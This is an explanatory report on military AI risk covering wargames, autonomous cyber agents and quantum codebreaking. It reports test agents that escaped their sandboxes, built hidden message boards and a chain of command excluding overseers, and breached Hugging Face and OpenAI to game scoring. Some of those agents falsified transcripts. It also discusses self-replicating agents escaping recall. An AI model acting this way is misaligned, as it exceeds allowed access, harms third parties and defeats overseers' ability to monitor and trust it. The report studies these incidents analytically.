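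The speed of those systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. Players also signaled resolve by changing how much autonomy their systems had. This resembles pre-delegation, and it suggests that a government could also lose control by putting its weapons on automatic so that the enemy notices, even if it has enough time to decide for itself. That would leave less time between replies just as the crisis became most dangerous.

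Wong and colleagues present the study as exploratory and recommend more games with other scenarios. One wargame can show that a sequence of events is conceivable, but not how likely it is. Another RAND study, for the US Air Force, found that a single technology usually enables a failure of deterrence rather than causing it. On that view, automated weapons would matter most when a political crisis had already given both sides a reason to fight.

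### Early tests of language models

A language model that drafts courses of action for military staff could raise k if it tends to recommend more force than a crisis calls for, even when a person approves every step. Several teams have tested for this tendency in simulated crises.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) put language models in charge of eight fictional nations. In each game, one model ran all eight for 14 simulated days. Each day, every nation could send messages and take up to three other actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. A separate model described the consequences. The team tested five models in three starting situations, with ten games for each combination, and scored every action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use.

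All five models escalated at the start, even when the situation was peaceful, and none significantly de-escalated later. In the peaceful situation, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26. In some games with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the score jumped by more than half in a single day, with no predictable pattern.

In that situation, nuclear strikes made up about 0.2% of GPT-3.5's actions. That averaged 1.2 strikes per game, because the eight nations took hundreds of actions between them. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. A version of GPT-4 without safety training used them in 7% of its actions, and once justified an attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it."

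These models are old, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues that obtained similar results with 12 newer models.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared people with language models in the same wargame, which Rivera and colleagues had not done. The study divided 214 national security experts into 48 teams that advised an American president. In the first of two rounds, Chinese militia vessels confronted a US carrier group near the Taiwan Strait. In the second, an American AI weapon had misfired and caused casualties among the Chinese crews. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated teams in the same situation.

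The models chose many actions about as often as people did. GPT-3.5 matched the human teams on 16 of the 21 actions, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9, so the newer models were not closer to human behavior by this measure. The differences between models and people could be serious. GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire on the Chinese vessels when the instructions included the president's priorities. One of those priorities was to avoid an escalating crisis, though it ranked below protecting American lives and the ships.

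### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a strategy scholar at King's College London, tested newer models in a more demanding game. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the Cold War rivals, in 21 games totaling 329 turns.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the game occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, and only the side responsible knew it was an accident.

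At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The table below shows the share of each model's games in which it reached or exceeded a given escalation level. A strategic threat is a threat to strike the enemy's homeland with nuclear weapons.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Strategic nuclear threat | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
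| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini made the only deliberate choice of all-out war. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because the game's accident rule turned a severe but lesser action into the most severe one. The models often reached high levels of escalation, where a random error can cause a catastrophe, whereas an error at a low level might cause a skirmish.

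They also did little to calm a crisis. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. The models could choose from eight concessions, ranging from a minimal one to complete surrender, but never chose any.

GPT-5.2 was cautious in games without a time limit, so a test using only those games would have made it look safe. It lost every such game it played against the other models. When the scenario set a final turn, it escalated far more and won 75% of its games.

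A known deadline of this kind made a loss on the last turn permanent but did not give GPT-5.2 less time to think, so it differs from the time pressure of a flash war. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) reports a similar effect in a different game, played 320 times with four models. War broke out in 65% of ordinary games, 42.5% of games in which the players could communicate, and every game with a known limit of exactly ten rounds. Game theorists expect a known ending to undermine cooperation, because nobody can punish a betrayal in the last round.

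### Why a later test found far less nuclear use

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from CSIS and the company Scale AI, is the largest later test. Each model answered separate multiple-choice questions and faced no opponent, unlike in Payne's tournament. Two specialists wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The team turned the scenarios into 9,514 prompts by changing the country that the model advised and adding sentences about the stakes. Eight models answered each prompt five times, producing about 380,000 responses.

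Every model chose nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers about escalation. Payne's 95% is much higher partly because it is a share of games rather than of single answers, and each game had about 31 decisions by the two sides together. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would include it at least once. The rest of the gap is probably because models in the games faced a hostile opponent, remembered earlier provocations and could win by escalating.

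Nuclear threats made up 8% to 22% of the answers, depending on the model, and were much more common than nuclear use. The answers also varied between runs, with all five agreeing on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24% of those prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once could not tell that the next run might give the opposite advice.

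The share of nuclear threats and nuclear use also varied with the country a model advised. Across all models, it was 31% for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Some of this difference may reflect real doctrine, because the models drew on each state's known policies in their reasoning.

### How much the simulations prove

Sceptics can fairly object that a simulation differs from a real command system. Payne himself writes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. In a real crisis, a recommendation would pass through staff officers, lawyers and commanders, any of whom could reject it, and forces would need time to carry it out. The high rates of nuclear use in his games therefore do not predict what a government with an AI adviser would do. The benchmark by Jensen and colleagues is closer to current military use, because planners often ask for options to compare.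 Its results give more reason to worry about unreliable advice and casual nuclear threats than about a model that pushes steadily for war.

Another objection is that the prompts produce the results. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of the experiment by Rivera and colleagues with a small model, Mistral 7B. To a prompt of about 1,800 words, they added fewer than 50 asking the model to think about de-escalation before acting. The average escalation score fell by 57% and nuclear strikes disappeared. Reducing the randomness of the model's output cut the score by up to 48%. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

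The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that results from an unmodified model are a poor guide to how a carefully configured one will behave. All eight nations in the game received the same calming instruction, but in a real crisis each government would write its own, and an enemy might instruct its model to win quickly. In terms of the simple model, Elbaum and Panter lowered k for both sides, but a government can lower it only for its own.

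Wording can also make a model more likely to choose nuclear options. When Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and raising the option of a strategic nuclear strike, the share of nuclear choices rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 points for GPT and GLM. The other five models showed no significant change. Officials in a real crisis might well believe that their state's survival was at stake and tell the model so.

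The third objection is that people escalate too, so a model that behaves aggressively in a wargame is not necessarily worse than the officials it would advise. In the study by Lamparth and colleagues, 94% of the human teams that had acted aggressively in the first round did so again in the second. Of those that had first tried to de-escalate, 65% turned aggressive after the weapon misfired. The figures for the models were higher, but not always by much. After a de-escalatory first round, GPT-4 turned aggressive in 73% of cases, within the margin of error of the human result, and GPT-4o in 86%.

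Models' use of nuclear weapons is harder to compare with the human record. No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, while models used them in nearly all of Payne's games. Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, but he also accepts that luck may partly explain the human record. Neither his study nor the benchmark had people answer the same questions, so neither can show that models are more willing to use nuclear weapons than human players would be.

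People have one advantage over the models in the existing comparison because they disagree. A president whose advisers are divided at least learns that the right response is in doubt. When Lamparth and colleagues told the models to simulate teams made up entirely of pacifists, and then teams of "aggressive sociopaths", the models' choices did not change significantly. The simulated advisers rarely argued, even when instructed to, and mostly stated a preference and agreed with one another.

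## Autonomous cyber operations and the agents that exceeded their limits

The language models in those wargames only chose moves, but an AI agent with access to a computer network can carry out an attack itself. In 2026, several agents attacked real systems that their operators had never meant them to target.

### The stages of an attack

Security specialists often divide a network attack into seven stages, following a model from the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. The attacker studies the target, prepares a way to exploit a weakness, and delivers it, for example by email or through a server exposed to the internet. Next the attacker runs code on the target's machine, secures lasting access and sets up a channel for sending commands. Finally, the attacker carries out the purpose of the attack, such as stealing data or shutting down equipment.

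*Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) argued that specialised AI tools could already complete each of the first six of a cyberattack's seven stages with little or no human help. The tools were weakest at the last stage, because an agent has to decide what to do with its access in a messy, unfamiliar network. Dubber and Lazar knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed an agent that carried out all seven stages. Since then, agents have completed whole attacks in tests and, in at least one case, against a real company.

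### What the tests measure

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, builds simulated company networks called cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to finish it. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to do so, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps per attempt, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed an average of 16.

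That network was an easy target because it had no active defenders, and the model started with access to it and faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, covers a much harder range. Zero Energy has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route in. It took five months to design, build and secure, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it, as The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported. The table shows how often models completed each range. Cooling Tower simulates a network that controls industrial equipment.

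| Range | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

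The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429. If real networks were no harder to break into than the range, a campaign against many organisations at once would be cheap for a state.

Many real networks are probably harder to break into than Zero Energy, the simulated network in AISI's test. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' own protections. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a configuration error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended, though they still had no login credentials. But the simulated network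 may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks it is possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks on their own. He does not think the test proves that they can evade a capable security team.

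AISI also tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a human expert would take. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of the tasks that the best models can complete 80% of the time was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Task length would grow almost threefold in a year at the older rate and almost sixfold at the newer one.

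Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, but nobody can say by how much. Only six tasks in the set take an expert eight hours or more, the longest takes 12, and the two models solved nearly all of those six. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives further reasons for caution. For most tasks, AISI used an expert's estimate of the time needed instead of timing someone. It also capped the amount of text a model could process per task, so the results understate what the models can do. It is well established that these capabilities are growing, but the figures do not show how agents would perform against a defended network.

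In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first time it had given a model that rating. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a broad goal. In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

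OpenAI wrote the definition, ran the tests and made the judgement, but an outside test also found a large improvement. The security company Irregular set Astra to attack current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 30% of the medium ones, compared with 15%. A model that fails most medium challenges can still be dangerous, because an attacker can try many targets and needs to breach only some of them.

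### Spies and criminals with AI agents

Anthropic reported the best-known state operation of this kind in November 2025. It said a group it called GTG-1002, which it judged with high confidence to be sponsored by the Chinese state, had used Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each attack. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September and banned the accounts as it identified them during a ten-day investigation.

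Claude also sometimes made things up, reporting login details that did not work or presenting public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic published too little technical evidence for outsiders to verify its account. If the account is right, the campaign shows how much work a spy agency can hand to an agent, though people still chose the targets and approved the important steps.

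Later attacks are harder to attribute. In November 2026 the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI models connected to ordinary hacking tools, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. The attackers exploited known weaknesses in ways a human could have, but the attacks were faster, more persistent and cheaper.

Later that month, an attack led Britain's Department for Work and Pensions to take its online services down. Prime Minister Andy Burnham called the attack "AI-enabled" but did not explain whether AI had helped human hackers or an agent had carried it out, as Alexander Martin reports in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (2026). The government has named no culprit, so the case is not yet evidence of a state operation or an autonomous one.

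### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran them as agents on isolated virtual computers, with no general internet access and no way for agents on different tasks to communicate. The agents got around both restrictions, set up a shared message board and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

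Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 700 of the about 1,200 agents that used the main message board joined the attack. Two of the investigators work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring sensors.

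OpenAI had several chances to notice earlier. In late May, more than six weeks before the attack, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on duty let the test continue. After the agents caused an outage on 4 July, the security team rebuilt the affected service. This erased the message board, but no one understood its importance. By 8 July agents had set up another message board.

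The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July, and the company disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not link the attack to its own agents until 20 July, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI did not stop the attack, because nobody there knew about it. The attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, and the investigators do not know why so many ended then. Other agents kept working their way into OpenAI's systems until 19 July, when a security alert led staff to start shutting the tests down.

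Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, so they looked for a way to cheat. Most already had the correct answer but wrongly inferred from a published paper that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the program did not check this, so the break-in could not have improved the agents' scores.

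Some agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised. One paused because its instructions did not cover an outside company's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The agents had set up their own chain of command, which included nobody at OpenAI.

Anthropic and Meta reported similar incidents. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. Meta said that its models had hacked real systems during testing, Axios reported.

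In August, AISI reported an incident of its own, in which agents with internet access took sustained action against real people, beyond the limits of their task. It paused its riskiest cyber tests and tightened its controls on internet access, as AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains. It also added live monitoring, and by 1 October it was able to resume most of its testing.

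### From test agents to military ones

These agents exceeded their limits even though no enemy interfered and no one told them to attack a real target. A military agent could do the same if its assigned target proved too difficult and an easier route led through a neutral country's network. Training could make this more likely. In one OpenAI training run, models sometimes received rewards after using methods their trainers had not intended, which reinforced the behaviour. An armed force would reward its agents for getting into networks, so it would have to be at least as careful about which methods it rewarded.

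At OpenAI, staff failed to understand what the agents were doing before they failed to stop them. They saw important signs but did not connect them, as had also happened before the Minab strike. The operators of a military agent might see even less, because the agent would have to hide its traffic from the enemy, which would also make it harder for them to monitor. Agents may also tamper with the records of their activity. Wijk and colleagues examined transcripts and found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of them, though only on a small scale.

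The incidents are weaker evidence about how an armed force would use such an agent. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards for its tests and accidentally given agents impossible tasks, whereas a cyber command might approve each target and limit an operation to a few hours. The agents also ran on OpenAI's computers, so the company could shut them down once it understood what was happening.

Better training may also help. OpenAI built a simulated test around the hardest tasks, in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its problem. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such an attack in 56% of tests and Astra in none. The result is encouraging, but the test was OpenAI's own and covered a situation the company already knew about.

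### When could an agent spread beyond recall?

Dubber and Lazar think a military cyber agent could cause a catastrophe without being a superintelligence. They expect states to design agents for attacking electricity, fuel or water systems, because the threat of cutting off an enemy's supply gives a government leverage. A small state without nuclear weapons might also want to pre-delegate retaliation to a "cyber dead hand", which would respond automatically if an enemy killed the state's leaders or cut it off from the internet. Rivalry would then push states to deploy agents before testing them fully.

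A runaway drone eventually needs fuel and ammunition, but a program can copy itself. Dubber and Lazar describe an agent that spreads copies across the world's networks, splits its model between many machines and replaces the parts that defenders remove. For this to work, the agent would have to be able to:

- break into new machines without help;
- copy its model to them and find enough computing power to run it;
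- replace copies faster than defenders remove them;
- keep working when its owner tries to call it back.

The Hugging Face agents met the condition about breaking in. They got into several organisations' systems and found unknown flaws on the way.

Nobody has publicly documented a military agent that copied itself and kept running on stolen machines. Models' self-replication skills have improved quickly in AISI's tests, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, but a test is far from a lasting escape. A large model's size makes it much harder to copy. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which would take about 22 hours to transfer at 100 megabits a second. NotPetya, a destructive Russian program that spread around the world in 2017, was only a few hundred kilobytes and would have transferred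 in a fraction of a second at the same speed. A large model also needs expensive processors, whose owners may notice someone else using them.

Dubber and Lazar reply that thieves have taken hundreds of gigabytes from large companies without being detected promptly. They add that an agent could put the full model only on machines with spare capacity, such as neglected cryptocurrency farms, and leave tiny programs elsewhere. They admit that a model split between distant machines would run slowly. They expect engineers to solve this within a few years, but they offer no demonstration.

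A simple calculation shows what replacing lost copies would require. Suppose defenders remove a share r of the copies each day. The remaining copies keep their number level only if each makes this many new ones a day:

r / (1 − r)

If defenders remove 30% of the copies each day, each remaining copy has to make about 0.43 new ones a day to keep their numbers steady, or one every 2.3 days. If they remove 80%, each has to make four a day, which is impossible if every transfer takes 22 hours and a copy can make only one at a time. An agent could therefore survive some detection, but it would need to hide well enough to keep the removal rate low. The closest example in 2026 was confined to one company, OpenAI, whose agents rebuilt a message board after the company had erased it. OpenAI did not yet know what it was dealing with.

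Whether the owner can call the agent back depends on its design. A state could build in a stop command, but the copies would have to receive it, and the enemy would try to find the command and use it. WannaCry, a worm that spread around the world in May 2017, stopped spreading when a British researcher registered a web address he had found in its code, not knowing that this would halt it. A digital signature on the stop command would keep outsiders from using it, unless they could forge the signature.

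Sceptics also say that autonomous agents are too fragile for the confusion of war. Dubber and Lazar answer that networks follow well-specified rules, so a machine can interpret them more easily than a battlefield. WannaCry and NotPetya together caused more than $14 billion in damage without any ability to adapt. Their answer is convincing on whether agents could cause damage, but much less convincing on whether they could persist, because organisations rebuilt their networks and recovered. On the public evidence, it is plausible that an agent could now cause serious harm for days, but an agent that nobody can remove is still only a prediction.

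### How a government might misread an intrusion

An agent could make a crisis worse even if it survived only briefly. Spying on a network and preparing to disable it both begin with gaining access, so a government that finds foreign code in its air-defence network may not be able to tell whether the intruder means to watch the network or switch it off. The political scientist Ben Buchanan calls the resulting fear the cybersecurity dilemma. States break into one another's networks partly to learn of threats early, but a state that discovers an intrusion sees it as a threat.

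It can remain unclear for years whether hackers are spying or preparing an attack. In February 2024 American agencies said that Chinese hackers known as Volt Typhoon had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years. The victims included energy and water organisations. Because these targets had little value for ordinary spying, the agencies judged that the hackers were preparing for disruption in a future conflict. The hackers had not yet disrupted anything, and China denied involvement.

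Identifying the attacker can also take longer than a crisis allows. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, intruders broke into American military computers. Officials suspected Iraq, but investigators eventually traced the intrusions to two teenagers in California and another in Israel.

AI agents add a difficulty that neither case had, because their operators may not know what they are doing. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to learn that its own agents were in Hugging Face's servers. If a military agent strayed into a rival's early-warning network, its government might deny responsibility in good faith and be wrong. The rival's analysts would look for a strategic motive and might never guess that the agent was pursuing some irrelevant detail of its instructions.

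The danger is greatest where the same network serves conventional and nuclear forces, which James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace calls entanglement. In a 2018 article in *International Security*, he gave the example of American early-warning satellites, which an enemy might attack in a conventional war because they can also help defend against conventional missiles. Washington might conclude that the enemy was blinding it before a nuclear strike. Earlier that year, the United States had announced that it might consider a nuclear response to a non-nuclear attack on its nuclear command or warning systems.

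Acton later extended the argument to cyber operations. Spies who want to know about an enemy's conventional forces may have to enter a system that also carries nuclear orders. An AI agent that picks its own route through a network might enter such a system without any person deciding that it was worth the risk. No such case is publicly known, and the most sensitive nuclear systems are isolated from the internet, which makes an accidental intrusion less likely.

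### Why cyberattacks have not led to war

So far, states have rarely answered a cyberattack with armed force. The United States and Israel are widely believed to have made Stuxnet, which damaged about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges before its discovery in 2010. Iran did not respond with missiles, although American officials blamed it for later cyberattacks on American banks. NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, and Western governments responded with public accusations, sanctions and criminal charges. In 2019, Israel bombed a building in Gaza where it said Hamas hackers worked, but the two sides were already exchanging fire.

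Cyber operations can take the place of physical force. After Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, President Trump called off air strikes, and American forces reportedly attacked Iranian computer systems instead. Ordinary people also seem to see cyberattacks and physical attacks differently. In survey experiments by Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider, Americans were less willing to support military retaliation for a cyberattack than for a physical attack with the same effects.

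This record is strong evidence that serious intrusions do not always start wars. NotPetya is the strongest example, because it spread far beyond its main target and still did not lead to fighting between Russia and NATO. The record is less reassuring about a nuclear crisis, because governments had weeks to investigate NotPetya and it did not disable anyone's missile warning. Past restraint also depended on people who chose their targets and could decide not to go further. An agent that exceeds its limits takes some of those choices away, though the victim's leaders can still choose how to respond.

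### Attack and defence

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do, and AISI reports that they have made significant advances in this with recent models. During its tests, Astra found two unknown flaws in widely used browser software, and OpenAI began reporting them to the people who maintain it. AI can also write repairs. In an August 2025 competition held by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, automated systems found 54 of 70 planted flaws and repaired 43.

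A software fix protects only those who install it. The NCSC now advises organisations to fix flaws within hours rather than days, which is hard for many companies. The attacks the NCSC has seen since September exploited known weaknesses. Defenders also have limited time before others obtain the same capabilities. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards, trail the best models by four to six months, according to AISI estimates cited by the NCSC, down from six to ten months in AISI's 2025 tests. The NCSC expects open-weight models to match Astra's cyber skills during 2027.

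Armed forces have some advantages over companies because they can isolate important networks, keep manual controls and staff a security team around the clock. But their equipment stays in use for decades, and they cannot withdraw a ship or a radar whenever someone finds a flaw. In 2018 the US Government Accountability Office reported that Pentagon testers had found serious cyber weaknesses in nearly all the weapon systems under development that they tested between 2012 and 2017. AI could find such flaws sooner, but someone would still have to repair and retest each system and return it to service before an enemy's agent found the same flaw.

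## How a quantum computer would break public-key encryption, and how close one is

The AI agents described so far got into networks through faults that somebody could repair. A codebreaking quantum computer would work even against software without faults, because it would solve the mathematical problems that protect RSA and elliptic-curve keys. Nobody has publicly shown such a machine, but since 2019 researchers have cut their estimates of the size it would need to break RSA from 20 million physical qubits to under 100,000.

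### How RSA works

An RSA public key contains N, the product of the secret primes p and q, and a second number, e. To encrypt a message, written as a number m, the sender raises m to the power e, divides by N and sends the remainder. The key's owner raises that remainder to a secret power d and divides by N again, which leaves m. This works if e × d leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (p − 1)(q − 1), so anyone who learns p and q can compute d. For example, if N = 33 (3 × 11) and e = 3, d is 7. The message 4 is sent as 31, the remainder when 4³ = 64 is divided by 33. To decrypt it, the owner divides 31⁷ by 33, which leaves 4.

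Factoring 33 is easy, but breaking a 2,048-bit key with the best known attack for ordinary computers takes about 2¹¹² operations, according to *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (Żarski, Miszczak and colleagues, 2026). A computer doing a billion billion of these operations a second would need about 160 million years.

### Shor's algorithm with the number 15

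In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could factor large numbers quickly. His algorithm turns factoring into a different problem, which is to find how often a sequence repeats. To factor 15:

1. Choose a number that shares no factor with 15, such as 7.
2. Divide each power of 7 by 15 and write down the remainders. They run 7, 4, 13, 1, 7, 4, 13, 1 and so on, repeating every 4 steps. This 4 is the period.
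3. Raise 7 to half the period, which gives 7² = 49.
4. Find the largest number that divides both 15 and 48 (49 − 1), which is 3, and the largest that divides both 15 and 50 (49 + 1), which is 5.

The method works because 7⁴ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 15, so 15 divides 7⁴ − 1. That number equals (7² − 1) × (7² + 1), or 48 × 50. Since 15 divides the product but neither 48 nor 50, one of its prime factors must divide 48 and the other must divide 50.

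Some starting numbers fail. For example, the powers of 14 repeat every 2 steps, but 14 + 1 is 15, which doesn't reveal a smaller factor. But Gidney and Ekerå (2019) explain in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* that at least half of the possible choices succeed. A few attempts are therefore usually enough.

Only step 2 needs a quantum computer. An ordinary computer can work out any single remainder in under a second, even for numbers with thousands of bits. But the period of a 2,048-bit number can be hundreds of digits long, so no ordinary computer could list the remainders until they repeat.

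A quantum computer can hold many exponents at once in a combined state called a superposition, and compute the remainders for all of them in one pass. Measuring the exponents now would return one of them at random, so the machine measures the remainder instead. If it gets 4, the exponents still in the superposition are 2, 6, 10, 14 and so on, always 4 apart. An operation called the quantum Fourier transform then makes the possible results interfere, and those that don't fit the spacing mostly cancel out. The machine measures what is left, and an ordinary computer calculates the period from it.

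Recent attack designs use a variant by Martin Ekerå and Johan Håstad that needs fewer multiplications. The quantum computer finds the sum p + q instead of the period. For 15 the sum is 8, and the factors are the two solutions of x² − 8x + 15 = 0, which are 3 and 5.

In elliptic-curve cryptography, the private key is a number, d. The owner adds a fixed point on a curve to itself d times and publishes the resulting point. A quantum computer using Shor's method would again find a repeating pattern, which reveals d. Elliptic-curve keys are much shorter than RSA keys of similar strength against ordinary computers, so a smaller quantum computer could break them.

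### Why symmetric encryption suffers far less

No one knows of a similar pattern in AES, the standard symmetric method. The best quantum attack known is Grover's algorithm, a general search that finds one key among n after about √n trials. A 128-bit AES key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, so Grover's algorithm needs about 2⁶⁴ trials.

Żarski and colleagues cite an estimate of 2,953 logical qubits for this attack, at most about twice what the newest attack on RSA needs. But the attack would take far too long. Even at a microsecond per trial, which is very generous, 2⁶⁴ trials would take about 585,000 years. Extra machines help little because the trials have to run one after another. A hundred machines that each searched a hundredth of the keys would finish only ten times faster than one machine. The American standards agency NIST therefore still approves AES-128, although several agencies recommend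 AES-256 for data that must stay secret for a long time.

AES does not protect the data, however, if the two sides used RSA or elliptic curves to agree on the AES key. An attacker who breaks that exchange gets the key without attacking AES.

### Why the machine needs so many qubits

Today's qubits make an error about once in every 1,000 to 10,000 operations, according to *Loss-correcting fault-tolerant quantum computing architecture for neutral atoms* (Sharma, Hirano and colleagues, 2026). Practical applications need error rates between one in a million and one in a trillion. Without error correction, a calculation with billions of steps would go wrong almost at once.

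An ordinary computer can correct errors by comparing several copies of each bit, but an unknown quantum state cannot be copied, and measuring it would destroy the superposition. The most widely studied solution, the surface code, spreads one logical qubit over a square grid of d × d data qubits. Another d² − 1 qubits sit between them and repeatedly check, in rounds called cycles, whether neighbouring data qubits are consistent, without revealing their values. A program called a decoder, running on an ordinary computer, uses the pattern of failed checks to infer which errors have probably occurred.

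In a standard approximation given by Dallaire-Demers, Doyle and Foo (2025), in *Brace for impact*, the error rate of the logical qubit is roughly:

0.1 × (physical error rate / 1%)^((d + 1)/2)

If physical qubits fail 0.1% of the time, each increase of d by 2 makes the logical qubit ten times more reliable. Above a threshold failure rate of about 1%, a larger grid makes the logical qubit less reliable.

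Google showed in 2024 that its hardware was below the threshold. Its largest logical qubit, with d = 7, failed in about 0.14% of cycles, and each increase of d by 2 cut the error rate by a factor of 2.14, much less than ten. An attack on RSA needs a failure rate of about one in 10¹⁵ cycles. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Gidney, 2025) describes a design that reaches this rate with d = 25 and 1,352 physical qubits for each active logical qubit. At Google's measured rate of improvement, each one would need d = 81 and about 13,400 physical qubits, so engineers need more reliable qubits as well as more of them.

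### How the estimates fell

In 2012, breaking RSA-2048 was estimated to require a billion physical qubits. Gidney and Ekerå reduced the estimate to 20 million in 2019, with a run time of 8 hours. In 2025, Gidney cut it to under a million without assuming better hardware.

Most of that second reduction came from arithmetic that needs fewer qubits and from denser storage. Earlier designs had to store intermediate results as long as N itself. Gidney built on a 2024 method that splits the calculation into many small ones and keeps only the leading digits of the result. The attack now needs about 1,400 logical qubits instead of about 6,200. Idle logical qubits are stored in a denser code that uses only 430 physical qubits each. In exchange, the number of Toffoli gates, the three-qubit operations that account for most of the computing resources required, roughly doubles to 6.5 billion. Each attempt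 takes about 12 hours and the attack needs about nine attempts, so Gidney allows a week.

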